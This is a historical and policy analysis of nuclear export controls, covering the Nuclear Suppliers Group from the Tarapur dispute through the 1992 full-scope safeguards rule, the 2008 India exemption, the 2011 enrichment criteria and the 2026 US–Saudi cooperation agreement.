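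India kept its power station running and its other plants closed to inspectors. The United States avoided an open break with India and a waiver of the Act, and kept inspectors at Tarapur. The two governments did not settle who could decide what happened to the used fuel. They concluded a general accord on reprocessing in 2010, but Washington kept the right to suspend its consent, as Chellaney (2010) noted in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*. He wrote that the earlier American cut-off had left Tarapur "high and dry" in the mid-1970s. That date is too early, since Carter was still authorising fuel in 1980, but the phrase shows how the episode was remembered in India.

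### What unilateral action achieved

India did not accept full-scope safeguards when Carter sent fuel or when American supply ended. Carter had defended the first shipment as a way to keep India talking, but two years later Ahearne found that the talks had made no progress. India's leaders evidently valued their freedom to build weapons more than American uranium, especially once they could get French uranium.

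Egypt is a better example of the Act's success. It ratified the NPT in 1981 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States the same year. But the Act was probably only one reason, since Egypt wanted reactors from several countries and had become a close American partner after making peace with Israel. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa did not accept inspection of all their plants until the 1990s, after large political changes at home.

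In the meantime they found other sellers. McGoldrick writes in *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* that Argentina and Brazil used lucrative contracts to reward suppliers that did not demand full-scope safeguards. In 1979 Argentina chose a West German company over a Canadian one for its third power reactor. South Africa, which could not obtain American fuel for its new Koeberg power station, found enriched uranium in Europe. These sales still brought inspectors to the supplied plants, but they made it easier for the buyers to keep inspectors out of other plants.

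The effect on America's reputation is harder to measure. Congress wanted the Act to make the United States a more reliable supplier to countries with good records. It ordered an expansion of enrichment capacity, and asked the president to propose a reserve of uranium and negotiate an international fuel authority, which was never created. Customers saw that Congress could add conditions to agreements already in force, and that a regulator and a few senators could then hold up a shipment for years. Many of them had doubted American supply since the halt in enrichment contracts in 1974. Tarapur gave them a second reason for doubt, since the shipments were held up even though India had a signed guarantee.

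Refusing to sell had some value even when the buyer went elsewhere. American fuel no longer supported a country with uninspected plants, and the United States could ask other suppliers to adopt the same rule without being accused of hypocrisy. France and West Germany refused for more than a decade, and the suppliers' group did not adopt the rule until 1992.

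## What the guidelines missed, and the stricter rules of 1992

The suppliers' group held no full meeting between September 1977 and March 1991, mainly because France would not accept full-scope safeguards. In those years Pakistan and Iraq bought equipment for secret enrichment programmes from firms in supplier countries. These sales often broke no rule the suppliers had agreed on, because the London Guidelines covered goods made especially for nuclear use, and much of what the two countries ordered was ordinary industrial equipment.

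### Pakistan buys parts instead of a plant

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor of URENCO, gave Pakistan the consortium's centrifuge designs in 1974. According to Stewart, he returned home in 1975 to run the enrichment programme and used his contacts among URENCO's European suppliers to buy equipment. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978, the year the IAEA published the guidelines.

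The rule on copied plants did not apply to Pakistan, which had not bought a centrifuge plant and so had made no promises about later ones. The trigger list included complete centrifuge assemblies, but Khan's buyers mainly ordered dual-use items, which British officials called "grey area" goods. The suppliers had mentioned such goods at their meetings in the 1970s but had not seriously discussed controlling them.

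A British official explained in January 1979 that Britain would seriously harm its own trade if it treated every grey-area export as though it were meant for a weapons programme. But if it approved every export with a reasonable stated purpose, some buyers would put the goods to other uses.

Britain learned of the enrichment programme through Pakistan's attempts to buy inverters, electrical devices with many industrial uses, including in lifts. Only certain types suit centrifuges, so British officials could tell from Pakistan's interest in them which route to a weapon it was taking. Stewart writes that Britain knew of the purchases as early as 1976, but the document he cites, an American memorandum of 28 March 1978 about a British inquiry, shows only that Britain knew by early 1978. If he is right about 1976, Britain took about two years to act.

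### Britain asks other governments one by one

Restricting inverter exports met resistance within the British government. In October 1978 "Dell" wrote to "Owen", presumably Edmund Dell, the trade secretary, and David Owen, the foreign secretary. Dell still doubted that export controls would prevent proliferation and feared their effect on other trade, but he gave way because he saw no other practical way to stop the export. He assumed that Britain would refuse a licence only if the inverters were suitable for centrifuges and the buyer was likely to use them for that purpose. He also thought it essential to persuade other countries to follow, since Pakistan could otherwise order from them.

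British diplomats approached eleven governments individually. They believed that firms in the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland made suitable inverters, and that firms in Canada, Japan, Australia, Austria, Sweden and Italy might be able to. They did not approach the Soviet Union, China, India, Spain, Israel, South Africa, Brazil or several other countries that could have made inverters.

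Nine of the eleven governments belonged to the suppliers' group, but Britain chose not to work through it. Britain mainly wanted to keep Pakistan from moving closer to the Soviet Union, and officials feared that Moscow would exploit any approach for political ends. France also preferred informal contacts. The United States ran its own diplomatic campaign but concentrated on reprocessing, when Pakistan was by then relying on enrichment.

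In 1981 Britain proposed common controls on centrifuge components, but to the Zangger Committee rather than the Nuclear Suppliers Group. British officials argued that the committee had more members, drew its authority from the NPT and was harder to accuse of being a club of nuclear "haves". They also seem to have wanted to make Switzerland, Claude Zangger's country, deal with the problem. The choice limited what they could achieve, because the committee's task was to interpret the phrase "especially designed or prepared", which excludes most dual-use goods. Some governments introduced their own controls in the following years, but slowly and on different items.

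### What Argentina and Iraq could buy

Argentina had not joined the NPT and had no need to disguise its purchases. McGoldrick recounts that Argentina, like Brazil, played suppliers off against one another by giving contracts to those that asked for safeguards only on the goods supplied.

Pedro Villagra Delgado presented Argentina's view, emphasising self-reliance, in a 1999 paper in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *2nd NSG International Seminar on the Role of Export Controls*. Argentine engineers worked on the power reactors and the heavy-water plant that their country ordered abroad, and learned enough for Argentina to become an exporter itself. Argentina had benefited from suppliers' looser terms and offered similar terms to its own customers. If a customer had no full-scope agreement, Argentina required safeguards only on the exported items. It supplied a 10-megawatt research reactor to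 Peru and a 1-megawatt one to Algeria, which had not yet joined the NPT. In 1987 it agreed to redesign Tehran's research reactor to run on fuel enriched to just under 20 percent instead of 90 percent.

Iraq's case was different because Iraq belonged to the NPT and already had full-scope safeguards. It hid its enrichment work from the inspectors, and in the 1980s it began to acquire equipment for an enrichment plant. Anthony and colleagues report that after the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors found that Iraq had carried out enrichment experiments at a laboratory in Tuwaitha. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA at the time, later said in a speech that Iraq had acquired "a vast assortment of equipment" despite the suppliers' controls, and had apparently also escaped detection by foreign intelligence services (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1997). Much of the equipment came from Western firms.

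In 1992 the suppliers adopted a requirement for full-scope safeguards and controls on dual-use goods. The safeguards requirement would not have stopped the sales to Iraq, but the dual-use controls would have given suppliers a reason to question Iraq's orders.

### Why the suppliers met again

The dates do not quite fit the explanation in most accounts, including Stewart's, that the group revived mainly because of the discoveries in Iraq. The Netherlands hosted the members in The Hague on 5–7 March 1991, after a working group had met in February. The Gulf War had ended only a week earlier, and the UN Security Council did not order the inspections that uncovered Iraq's programme until April.

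Alec Baer, a Swiss official who once chaired the group, thought the timing of the Dutch invitation was a coincidence. He recalled that the United States had been trying for some time to control dual-use goods. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group that drew up the dual-use rules, also denied that Iraq had suddenly revealed the problem, but he gave the war much of the credit for the support that made early agreement possible. Iraq therefore seems to explain the suppliers' quick agreement better than their decision to meet.

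At the NPT members' 1990 review conference, the committee responsible for Article III had also called on suppliers to coordinate controls on goods the article did not cover, and to require full-scope safeguards. Meanwhile, COCOM, the committee through which Western governments restricted exports to communist countries, was removing nuclear-related items from its list as the Cold War ended.

Stewart does not consider the Cold War a significant barrier to progress within the group, but his own documents show that Britain did not use the group in 1978 partly for fear of Soviet exploitation. By 1991 that fear had faded. The Soviet representative in Vienna at first told the British that the group should not meet again in its old form and should include large customers such as India. Moscow regretted the absence of new suppliers but welcomed the meeting. The members called the meeting informal,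 partly to satisfy the Soviet side.

France removed the main obstacle to full-scope safeguards. By March 1991 it had told others that it was ready to accept the safeguards and was reconsidering its position on the NPT. Charles de Gaulle's policy of staying outside the treaty made less sense after the Cold War, and would have weakened France's credibility as it launched new disarmament initiatives. France announced in June 1991 that it would join, and did so on 3 August 1992. The suppliers had adopted the full-scope rule four months before France joined, so the French change of policy mattered more than the formal accession.

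West Germany had sided with France against full-scope safeguards in 1977, but by October 1991 Germany required them as national policy and proposed, with Australian support, adding them to the guidelines. Nonproarchive's *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023), an archive's summary of a British file, records that delegates at a meeting of the dual-use working group learned that Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands had adopted the same policy. Italy said it intended to do so. A supplier loses little business by refusing a sale that its main competitors will also refuse, so each of these decisions made the next one easier.

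### Full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply

The group, which now had 27 members, met in Warsaw from 31 March to 3 April 1992. Under its new policy, set out in full in the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), members should not authorise exports of trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless that state has a safeguards agreement in force covering all nuclear material in its "current and future peaceful nuclear activities". The buyer does not have to join the NPT, although members may set stricter conditions of their own.

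In exceptional cases, the policy allows a member to supply a country that lacks full-scope safeguards if the export is "essential for the safe operation of existing facilities" and those facilities are under safeguards. The member should inform the other members and, "if appropriate", consult them, but it does not need their consent.

The policy also does not apply to "existing agreements and contracts". The members only underlined the importance of bringing all supplies into line with it. British officials reported a presumption that this would happen as soon as possible, which is firmer than anything in the text. The members did not define an agreement, so it is unclear whether a general agreement on nuclear cooperation, which two governments can sign without ordering anything, exempts a reactor they order years later.

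If Veltania, the hypothetical country outside the NPT, had ordered a centrifuge plant in 1993, it would first have had to open its home-built reactor to inspectors. It could then not have used that reactor to make plutonium for a bomb without breaking a safeguards agreement. But if it had signed the contract in 1991, the supplier could still have delivered the plant under the old terms. A member could also have sent an essential safety part for Veltania's safeguarded imported reactor, but not for the home-built one.

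The members kept this policy separate from the guidelines. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1992), which reproduces the guidelines as revised that July, still mentions only safeguards on the items supplied. It also repeats the old appeal for "restraint" in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants, because the members could not agree on anything stricter.

Fritz Schmidt, an Austrian official who chaired the Zangger Committee, argued at the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1997 seminar that the NPT had required full-scope safeguards from the start. Most exporters had rejected that reading for two decades. In 1995 the treaty's members endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition of new supply, so the suppliers' rule gained the support of many of the countries it applied to.

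Argentina adopted the guidelines in a decree of 9 April 1992, six days after the Warsaw meeting. Its president announced the new regime on 27 April, according to the IAEA's *Information Circulars*. Argentina required full-scope safeguards from its customers. It also banned all exports of enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water technology, and in that respect its rules were stricter than the group's. The Warsaw agreement cannot be the main reason for the new rules, because Argentina had been opening its programme to Brazil since the mid-1980s, after returning to democracy. But Argentina could no longer expect the main suppliers to compete by asking for less inspection. It joined the group in 1994.

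### Controls on dual-use goods

At The Hague, the members had set up a working group on dual-use goods, which met four times in nine months and finished in January 1992. It produced a new set of guidelines and a list of some 65 items, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992), in its statement from Warsaw, called "the most important export control initiative of recent years". The IAEA published them as Part 2 of INFCIRC/254, and the trigger list and its rules became Part 1. Douglas Hogg, a British minister, told parliament that members intended to apply the new controls by the end of 1992 (Hansard, *HC Deb 15 July 1992 vol 211 c735W*, 1992).

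The suppliers could not add these items to the trigger list, because a government cannot ask the IAEA to inspect every factory that buys an industrial machine. The new controls therefore depend on how the buyer will use the item. A later edition of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* says that suppliers should not authorise exports for use in nuclear explosives or unsafeguarded fuel-cycle work in a non-nuclear-weapon state.

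| | Trigger list (Part 1) | Dual-use list (Part 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Goods covered | Nuclear material, and equipment made especially for nuclear use | Goods that also have ordinary industrial uses |
| What the exporting government must decide | Whether the buyer accepts the common conditions | Whether the buyer's stated use is believable |
| Safeguards | On all the buyer's nuclear material, with the exceptions agreed in 1992 | No general requirement, but no exports for nuclear work outside safeguards |

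Officials thus had to make the judgement that had troubled the British in 1979 for every export, and buyers could mislead them. Richard Stratford, a State Department official, told the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1999 seminar that buyers for weapons programmes often used front companies and certificates that misstated where goods were going. When one supplier refused them, they quickly tried another.

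Some members also had their own weapons programmes to protect. The British defence ministry worried that suppliers might apply the dual-use rules to nuclear-weapon states as well, which could have made it harder to buy items for Britain's weapons.

### Denial notices and the no-undercut rule

The members set out how they would work together in a memorandum of understanding, which provides for at least one meeting a year, exchanges of information, and notices of refused exports. They adopted it through notes dated 3 April 1992, except Russia's, which was dated 16 June, according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (1992), which reprints the memorandum.

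When a government refuses to license a dual-use export, it sends a denial notice to Japan's mission in Vienna, which serves as the group's point of contact. The notice describes the item and explains the refusal. Japan passes it to all the members so that they can watch for the same order in their own countries, but the refusal binds only the government that made it.

Denial notices make a no-undercut rule possible. Each member promises to consult any member that has refused a sale before selling the same item to the same buyer. Suppose Britain turns down an order for inverters because it doubts the buyer's story, and the buyer then goes to a Swiss firm. The Swiss government already has the British notice, so it must consult Britain before deciding. In 1978 Britain had to take its concerns to eleven governments separately, and none of them had promised to consult it before approving a sale.

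A government is more willing to give up a sale if it will learn when another supplier tries to make the same sale. But the rule requires only consultation, so Switzerland could consult Britain and still approve the order. The rule also takes effect only after a refusal, so if the first government a buyer approaches believes the buyer's story, the others get no warning.

Notices are also useful only if they arrive before the buyer's next order. By 1994 members were concerned about delays in circulating them and moved to share them by computer. Baer reported in 1999 that members denied less than 1 percent of export requests on average, which suggests that the controls had not seriously obstructed trade. The rate does not measure how many suspicious buyers avoided applying or received licences by lying.

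### Did the group function before 1991?

Stewart argues that the suppliers created only an incomplete group in the 1970s and made it functional in the 1990s. They had left full-scope safeguards, dual-use goods and the exchange of information unsettled, and then stopped meeting with no plan to resume. He thinks that if they had kept meeting, they would probably have used the group to coordinate controls on what Pakistan and Iraq were buying. William Burr, a historian at the National Security Archive, by contrast regards the group of the 1970s as an enduring institution. The group itself dates its establishment to 1975.

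What happened while the group was not meeting is good evidence for Burr's view. Anthony and colleagues write that the guidelines continued to shape members' export policies in the 1980s, and that members consulted one another bilaterally. Baer thought the guidelines had worked adequately. He noted that membership rose from 15 to 27 between 1977 and 1991, about 0.86 members a year. From then until 1998, while the group was meeting annually and actively seeking new members, it grew by about 1.14 a year, and he doubted that the difference was significant. The text also lasted. The revised Part 1 of July 1992 kept the sixteen paragraphs of 1978, and its annex kept the 20-year presumption about copied plants.

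Stewart has the stronger case on how the group dealt with new problems. New members could adopt the 1978 guidelines without a meeting, but extending the guidelines to dual-use goods required the unanimous consent of existing members. Britain had discovered this gap by 1978, but the suppliers did not close it until 1992. The Zangger Committee met throughout this period, but its task was too narrow for it to close the gap.

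He is less convincing on what regular meetings would have achieved. Britain bypassed the group in 1978 partly because it did not want to raise Pakistan with the Soviet Union, which would have attended any meeting. In 1981 Britain preferred the Zangger Committee partly because the suppliers' group had a bad reputation among developing countries. Britain's trade ministry disliked the controls, and France could have vetoed a common list. With more meetings, the members might have shared information about Pakistan's orders earlier, but they could hardly have agreed on a dual-use list before their governments were willing to restrict ordinary industrial exports.

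## Exceptions and disputes under the stricter rules, 1993–2026

The full-scope rule of 1992 still allowed two kinds of sale to a country with uninspected plants. A member could deliver goods under an older agreement, or supply something essential to the safety of a plant already under safeguards. Neither exception had clear limits. Russia used both to supply India, China used the first to supply Pakistan, and in 2008 the members exempted India from the rule altogether. At American urging, they tightened the guidelines on enrichment and reprocessing in 2011. By 2026 the United States had signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that could lead it to break those guidelines.

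### Russia's reactors and fuel for India

The Soviet Union signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with India in 1988. Ten years later Russia was planning to build two large power reactors for India at Kudankulam, on the southern coast. Russia argued that the 1992 rule did not apply, because the agreement predated it. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs 2017) recounts that the United States asked for documents showing that the 1988 agreement had included a commercial contract for these reactors. Russia did not provide them, and the sale went ahead.

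Russia's interpretation allowed a supplier to keep selling new reactors under an old agreement indefinitely. The American interpretation fit the members' aim of bringing all supplies under the rule as soon as possible, but the United States could not enforce it.

In 2001 Russia also sent fuel to Tarapur, the American-built power station whose fuel supply had divided Washington and New Delhi after 1978, this time citing the safety exception. Tarapur was under safeguards, so the shipment met part of the test, but it is hard to see why the fuel was essential for safety. A reactor that runs out of fuel stops producing electricity, but its operators can still shut it down and keep it cool.

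According to Hibbs, virtually all the other members thought these exports violated the guidelines, and Russia suspended the fuel supply in 2004. In 2006 Russia invoked the same unchanged exception again and met little opposition. By then the United States also wanted to sell to India.

### The exemption for India

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that their countries would negotiate a nuclear cooperation agreement. India would keep its weapons, so the agreement required the suppliers' group to make an exception to its full-scope rule. American officials first considered setting criteria that India would have to meet. But the United States, France and Russia, which all hoped to sell India reactors, insisted on an exception for India alone. Criteria might have let another country, such as Pakistan, claim the same treatment later.

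The members granted the exception on 6 September 2008. They could now sell India trigger-list items for civil plants under IAEA safeguards, while India kept its military plants closed to inspectors. Their statement listed India's existing commitments to separate its civil plants from its military ones, accept safeguards on the civil ones, and sign an additional protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors more information and access to more sites. India had also committed to follow the group's guidelines in its own exports, withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lacked it, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Under a plan it had presented in 2006, India would place 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards by 2014.

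Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to agree. The holdouts wanted the exemption to end automatically if India tested another device, and they wanted to rule out sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. A first meeting in August failed. On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly repeated his country's promise not to test, which made it easier for the holdouts to give way. Washington was also putting heavy diplomatic pressure on them. The final statement provided for consultations if circumstances required them, but not for an automatic end to trade.

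Supporters argued that more than thirty years of refusing to trade had not persuaded India to disarm or join the NPT. They said the exemption would at least bring more of its reactors under inspection and commit it to the suppliers' export rules. India also had a better export record than Pakistan, where Abdul Qadeer Khan had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Opponents objected, as in the Tarapur dispute, that India would get civil trade without giving up nuclear weapons and that imported fuel would free its own scarce uranium for its weapons programme. For example, if a small heavy-water power reactor that used 30 tonnes of natural uranium a year switched to imported fuel, India could irradiate the saved uranium in a military reactor. If that reactor produced 0.9 kilograms of plutonium per tonne, India would gain about 27 kilograms a year, more than three of the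 IAEA's significant quantities. The exemption removed uranium supply as a limit on Indian plutonium production, but India would still need enough military reactor capacity to irradiate the extra uranium.

The opponents had the stronger case on the rule, because India obtained a permanent exemption and kept the right to build more weapons. The commercial benefits to the United States were smaller than promised. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that no American company had sold India a reactor by September 2026, 18 years after the exemption.

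### China's reactors for Pakistan

China joined the suppliers' group in 2004, after agreeing to sell Pakistan two power reactors at Chashma. It told the other members it would continue to supply fuel for those reactors but did not mention any plans for more. In 2010 it disclosed that it would build two more, Chashma-3 and Chashma-4, and argued that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them.

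The guidelines as revised in 2011, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), exempt agreements that a later member drew up before it adhered to the rules. China could therefore rely on an agreement made as late as 2004, whereas Russia had needed one from before April 1992. But China, like Russia, gave the group no proof of a contract for the new reactors. The United States formally contested China's claim to the exemption from 2010. The group as a whole stopped pursuing the matter, and China later built reactors at Karachi as well.

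In a May 2010 policy statement, *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, China's foreign ministry said it "attaches great importance" to the group's role in preventing proliferation. The United States had just won a far larger exception for India, which had uninspected plants of its own, so China's position was not simply hypocritical. During the talks on that exception, China had called for "non-discrimination", which many members took to mean equal treatment for Pakistan.

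Victor Gilinsky warned in 1980 that an exemption for India would lead other countries to seek their own. The Chinese sales partly support his prediction. Pakistani officials said in 2006 that China intended to export more reactors but would not announce them until the American agreement with India had won approval. China thus had its plan before the members exempted India and might have carried it out anyway, but the exemption made the plan easier to defend.

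### From "restraint" to criteria

While these sales tested the full-scope rule, the members were negotiating over enrichment and reprocessing plants. In February 2004, after the exposure of Khan's network, Bush called on suppliers to refuse such technology to any state that did not already have full-scale, working plants. The proposal would have been simple to apply, since officials would only have had to check whether a buyer already had such a plant. It would also have permanently divided NPT members into those that could buy the technology and those that could not, regardless of their conduct.

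Many governments saw this as a breach of the promise of peaceful nuclear cooperation in Article IV of the treaty. Canada, a large uranium producer with no enrichment plant, wanted to keep the option of enriching its own uranium. The G8, a group of leading industrial countries, agreed in 2004 to start no new transfers for a year and renewed the pause while the talks continued.

The suppliers gradually replaced Bush's test with criteria that any country could in principle meet. Argentina and Brazil, which had no additional protocol, resisted making one compulsory. The suppliers resolved this by accepting a regional inspection arrangement as an alternative, and the two countries already had a joint inspection agency.

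The members agreed on the new text in June 2011. It changed the guidelines of 1978 in several ways:

| | 1978 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to sell | Suppliers "should exercise restraint" | Suppliers "should not authorise" the sale unless the buyer meets every criterion |
| Buyer's record | No test | An NPT member in full compliance, with no serious unresolved breach of safeguards |
| Buyer's exports | Controls on passing on the supplied goods | Follows the group's guidelines and has reported effective export controls to the UN Security Council |
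| Safeguards | On the supplied plant and copies of it | On all nuclear material, with an additional protocol or an accepted interim arrangement |
| Enrichment above 20 percent | Only with the supplier's consent | Suppliers seek a legally binding promise against it, and a design that makes it difficult |
| Copying an enrichment plant | Safeguards on copies | Suppliers try to prevent copying |

Under the last and most practical change, a supplier of established enrichment technology should avoid handing over design and manufacturing know-how, and should supply the plant under conditions that do not allow the buyer to reproduce it. In this arrangement, usually called a "black box" sale, the buyer owns or hosts a working plant without learning how to build its machines.

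The rules were more flexible for countries that already held the technology. Partners in a joint enterprise such as URENCO could keep sharing know-how among themselves. Companies could also develop new enrichment methods together, but the black-box rule had to cover transfers of the resulting plants and equipment before anyone deployed a prototype.

The Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026) rightly credits the United States with leading the effort to tighten the rules, but the members rejected Washington's original principle. Under the 2011 text, "all States that meet the criteria" are eligible to buy enrichment plants, including those that have never had one. The text also bars such sales to India because it has not joined the NPT. The 2008 exemption therefore lets India buy reactors and fuel, but not the technology most useful for weapons.

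### India's membership bid and the limits of consensus

India could buy from the group's members, but it had no vote on their rules. President Barack Obama announced his support for Indian membership in late 2010, and the group began considering it in 2011. In 2016 the United States pressed hard for a decision before Obama left office, and Hibbs writes that by the end of that year it may have overcome nearly all the resistance except China's.

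China first linked its consent to India's membership to its own admission to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missile exports, but Washington opposed admitting China. It later demanded that India join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons. Since Pakistan is also outside the treaty, many members concluded that China was more interested in keeping India out than in getting Pakistan in. Some members and Indian diplomats attributed this to rivalry with India, which could have used membership to support its claim to a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

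China's objection in principle was still reasonable. A group that exists to stop the spread of nuclear weapons would have admitted a country that had built them outside the NPT. The practical case for admission was that India had its own reactors, enrichment and reprocessing, which made it a major potential exporter, and that the group could influence it more easily as a member. But India had already promised in 2008 to follow the guidelines, so the group had less to gain from admitting it.

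Another danger was that India, once a member, would use its veto against Pakistan. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group, got India to agree in principle not to do so. The bid still failed. The group had 48 members in 2026, the same number as in 2017.

During the Cold War, the superpowers kept their rivalry out of the group. Hibbs attributes the change since then partly to competition for reactor sales and partly to the decline of American influence and the American reactor industry. Each large supplier also had a partner to protect, either India or Pakistan. Because the group decides by consensus, none of these suppliers can formally weaken the guidelines without the others' consent, but a supplier that stretches the guidelines can also block the members from condemning it.

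Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 put two members at war, each with a veto, but the group continued to meet with both of them in it. It held its 34th plenary in Cape Town on 21–25 July 2025, the group's fiftieth anniversary year (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2025). According to slides the group prepared for the NPT review conference (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026), members have a consultative group below the annual plenary, as well as separate meetings for exchanging information, for licensing and enforcement officials, and for technical experts. This routine work can continue while governments disagree about membership.

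The war has had a clearer effect on nuclear trade. An American law will end imports of Russian reactor fuel after 2028, and the United States has little enrichment capacity of its own. American officials therefore have more reason to want new enrichment plants, at home and possibly abroad.

The NPT's members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 for their eleventh review conference but failed to reach consensus, according to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026* (2026). They therefore adopted no new common position on exports. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also failed. The suppliers still cite the 2010 action plan, which encourages all states to use internationally negotiated guidelines when they write their own export controls.

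### The US–Saudi agreement of 2026

Saudi Arabia has wanted its own fuel cycle, including uranium enrichment, for years. It belongs to the NPT, but in 2018 its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said it would build a nuclear weapon "as soon as possible" if Iran did. Talks with Washington lasted more than a decade, mainly because the Saudis would not accept an additional protocol or give up enrichment and reprocessing. The United Arab Emirates had agreed in 2009 to forgo both technologies.

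President Donald Trump's administration dropped these demands. The two energy ministers signed a cooperation agreement in July 2026, the American on the 20th and the Saudi on the 22nd. It does not immediately give Saudi Arabia an enrichment plant. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the agreement, describes several steps from its text:

1. The two governments spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia would be commercially viable.
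2. If they then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement to 5 percent.
3. After a further study, they may raise the limit to 20 percent.
4. The transfer of an American plant or American technology would require more consultations and domestic approvals. The United States would not hand over centrifuge designs.

The higher limit matters because going from 5 to 20 percent is most of the remaining work of reaching weapons grade.

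One possibility is an American-run black-box plant, where Saudi engineers would not have direct access to the centrifuges. They might still learn something from the joint study or from the information their regulator needed, and the Saudi government could seize the plant after a quarrel with Washington. Davenport's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia could enrich by itself or with another foreign partner after ten years if the first study does not support enrichment.

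The main conflict with the 2011 criteria is over safeguards. Saudi Arabia has full-scope safeguards, but instead of an additional protocol it will accept a special agreement with the United States, which the IAEA would carry out. Inspectors could visit the sites of joint work at 24 hours' notice and take environmental samples. They would apparently gain no new right to visit suspected secret sites elsewhere, which the additional protocol was largely designed to provide.

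The 2011 text lets a supplier accept "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA" until the buyer has an additional protocol in force. American officials could argue that the Saudi arrangement qualifies, because the IAEA's board has to approve it. But the clause allows such agreements "pending" an additional protocol, and Saudi Arabia has refused one. An arrangement limited to certain sites is also a poor substitute for the Argentine-Brazilian system, which covers all nuclear material in both countries.

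Saudi Arabia may fail another of the criteria as well:

| 2011 guideline | Saudi case |
|---|---|
| NPT membership | Met |
| Additional protocol, or an interim arrangement | Disputed |
| Effective export controls | The US government's own assessment finds no comprehensive controls |
| Enrichment no higher than 20 percent | Consistent, if the limit is binding on the plant |
| No transfer of know-how that allows copying | Consistent, if a black box works |
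| Consultation with other suppliers before a transfer | Not yet due |

Signing the agreement does not break the guidelines, which apply when a supplier authorises a transfer. Washington still has at least two years in which it could insist on an additional protocol, and Saudi Arabia could pass export control laws in that time. But the American government gave up its best opportunity to demand the protocol when it signed.

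Supporters argue that the agreement will bring American companies reactor sales worth tens of billions of dollars and give Washington influence over the Saudi programme. They add that Saudi Arabia could otherwise turn to Russia or China. Henry Kissinger reasoned similarly in 1975, when he expected France to replace West Germany as Brazil's supplier. This last argument is weaker for enrichment than for reactors. Neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and Russia has a commercial reason not to help customers make their own fuel, because it prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply.

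Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the agreement, saying the United States would not make any agreement "that leads to the risk of proliferation", as Africanews' *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement* (2026) reports. As a senator, he had co-written a bill that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept the additional protocol and renounce enrichment and reprocessing. Alexander Bollfrass, of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, criticised the agreement as "a revolutionary new approach".

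After the signing, Trump confused matters by writing on social media that approval depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. He also posted that there would be "no enrichment", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *U.S.‑Saudi Nuclear Deal Invites Proliferation Risks … Unless Safeguards Are Written In* (2026). The text he sent to Congress on 24 August contains neither condition.

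Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review the agreement, which takes effect unless both houses pass a resolution against it. The president can veto that resolution, so opponents would probably need two-thirds of each house to block the agreement. On 3 December 2026, AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, wrote in *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) that it expected the agreement to take effect later that month. The Democrats had won both houses in November, and the new Congress could still obstruct the agreement's implementation.

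The agreement may affect other countries before anyone builds a plant in Saudi Arabia. The United Arab Emirates can ask to renegotiate its own promise if a neighbour gets better terms from Washington. Trump wants Iran to stop enriching for 15 to 20 years, and Iran can ask why it should accept a long suspension and an additional protocol when Saudi Arabia does not have to.

### South Korea's requests

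South Korea, by contrast, could come into conflict with American policy without importing enrichment technology. It has a large reactor industry, belongs to the suppliers' group and has an additional protocol in force. A supplier could probably sell it an enrichment plant within the 2011 criteria. The main legal restraint is its cooperation agreement with the United States, which gives Washington a say over what South Korea does with American-supplied material.

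South Korean governments have long wanted to enrich uranium for their reactors and reprocess the spent fuel that is filling their storage pools. The current agreement with the United States allows enrichment below 20 percent if a joint high-level commission approves it. The United States opposed this until November 2025, when Trump agreed to support South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. By September 2026 the two governments were negotiating the scope of an enrichment programme, which would not use American technology.

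The suppliers' guidelines have little bearing on an enrichment plant that South Korea designs and builds itself. The plant would be under full IAEA inspection, with far better access for inspectors than in Saudi Arabia. But South Korea tried to start a weapons programme in the 1970s, faces a nuclear-armed neighbour, and has politicians who openly favour a bomb. Inspectors could report a decision to misuse the plant, but the government would already have the means to make weapons-grade uranium.

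## What supplier restraint achieved and what it cost

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people expected in 1974. Supplier restraint may explain part of the difference, but it is hard to say how much, because nobody can observe what a buyer would have done with a plant it never received.

Buyers that gave way may have wanted weapons less than those that persisted, or had more to lose. South Korea relied on American troops, so it might have abandoned its weapons programme even if France had delivered the reprocessing plant. Conversely, if suppliers mostly refused the buyers they suspected, refusal will seem less effective than it was, because those buyers were the most determined. The suppliers also tightened their rules while more countries were joining the NPT and the United States was beginning to threaten sanctions, so a fall in the number of weapons programmes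 could have several causes.

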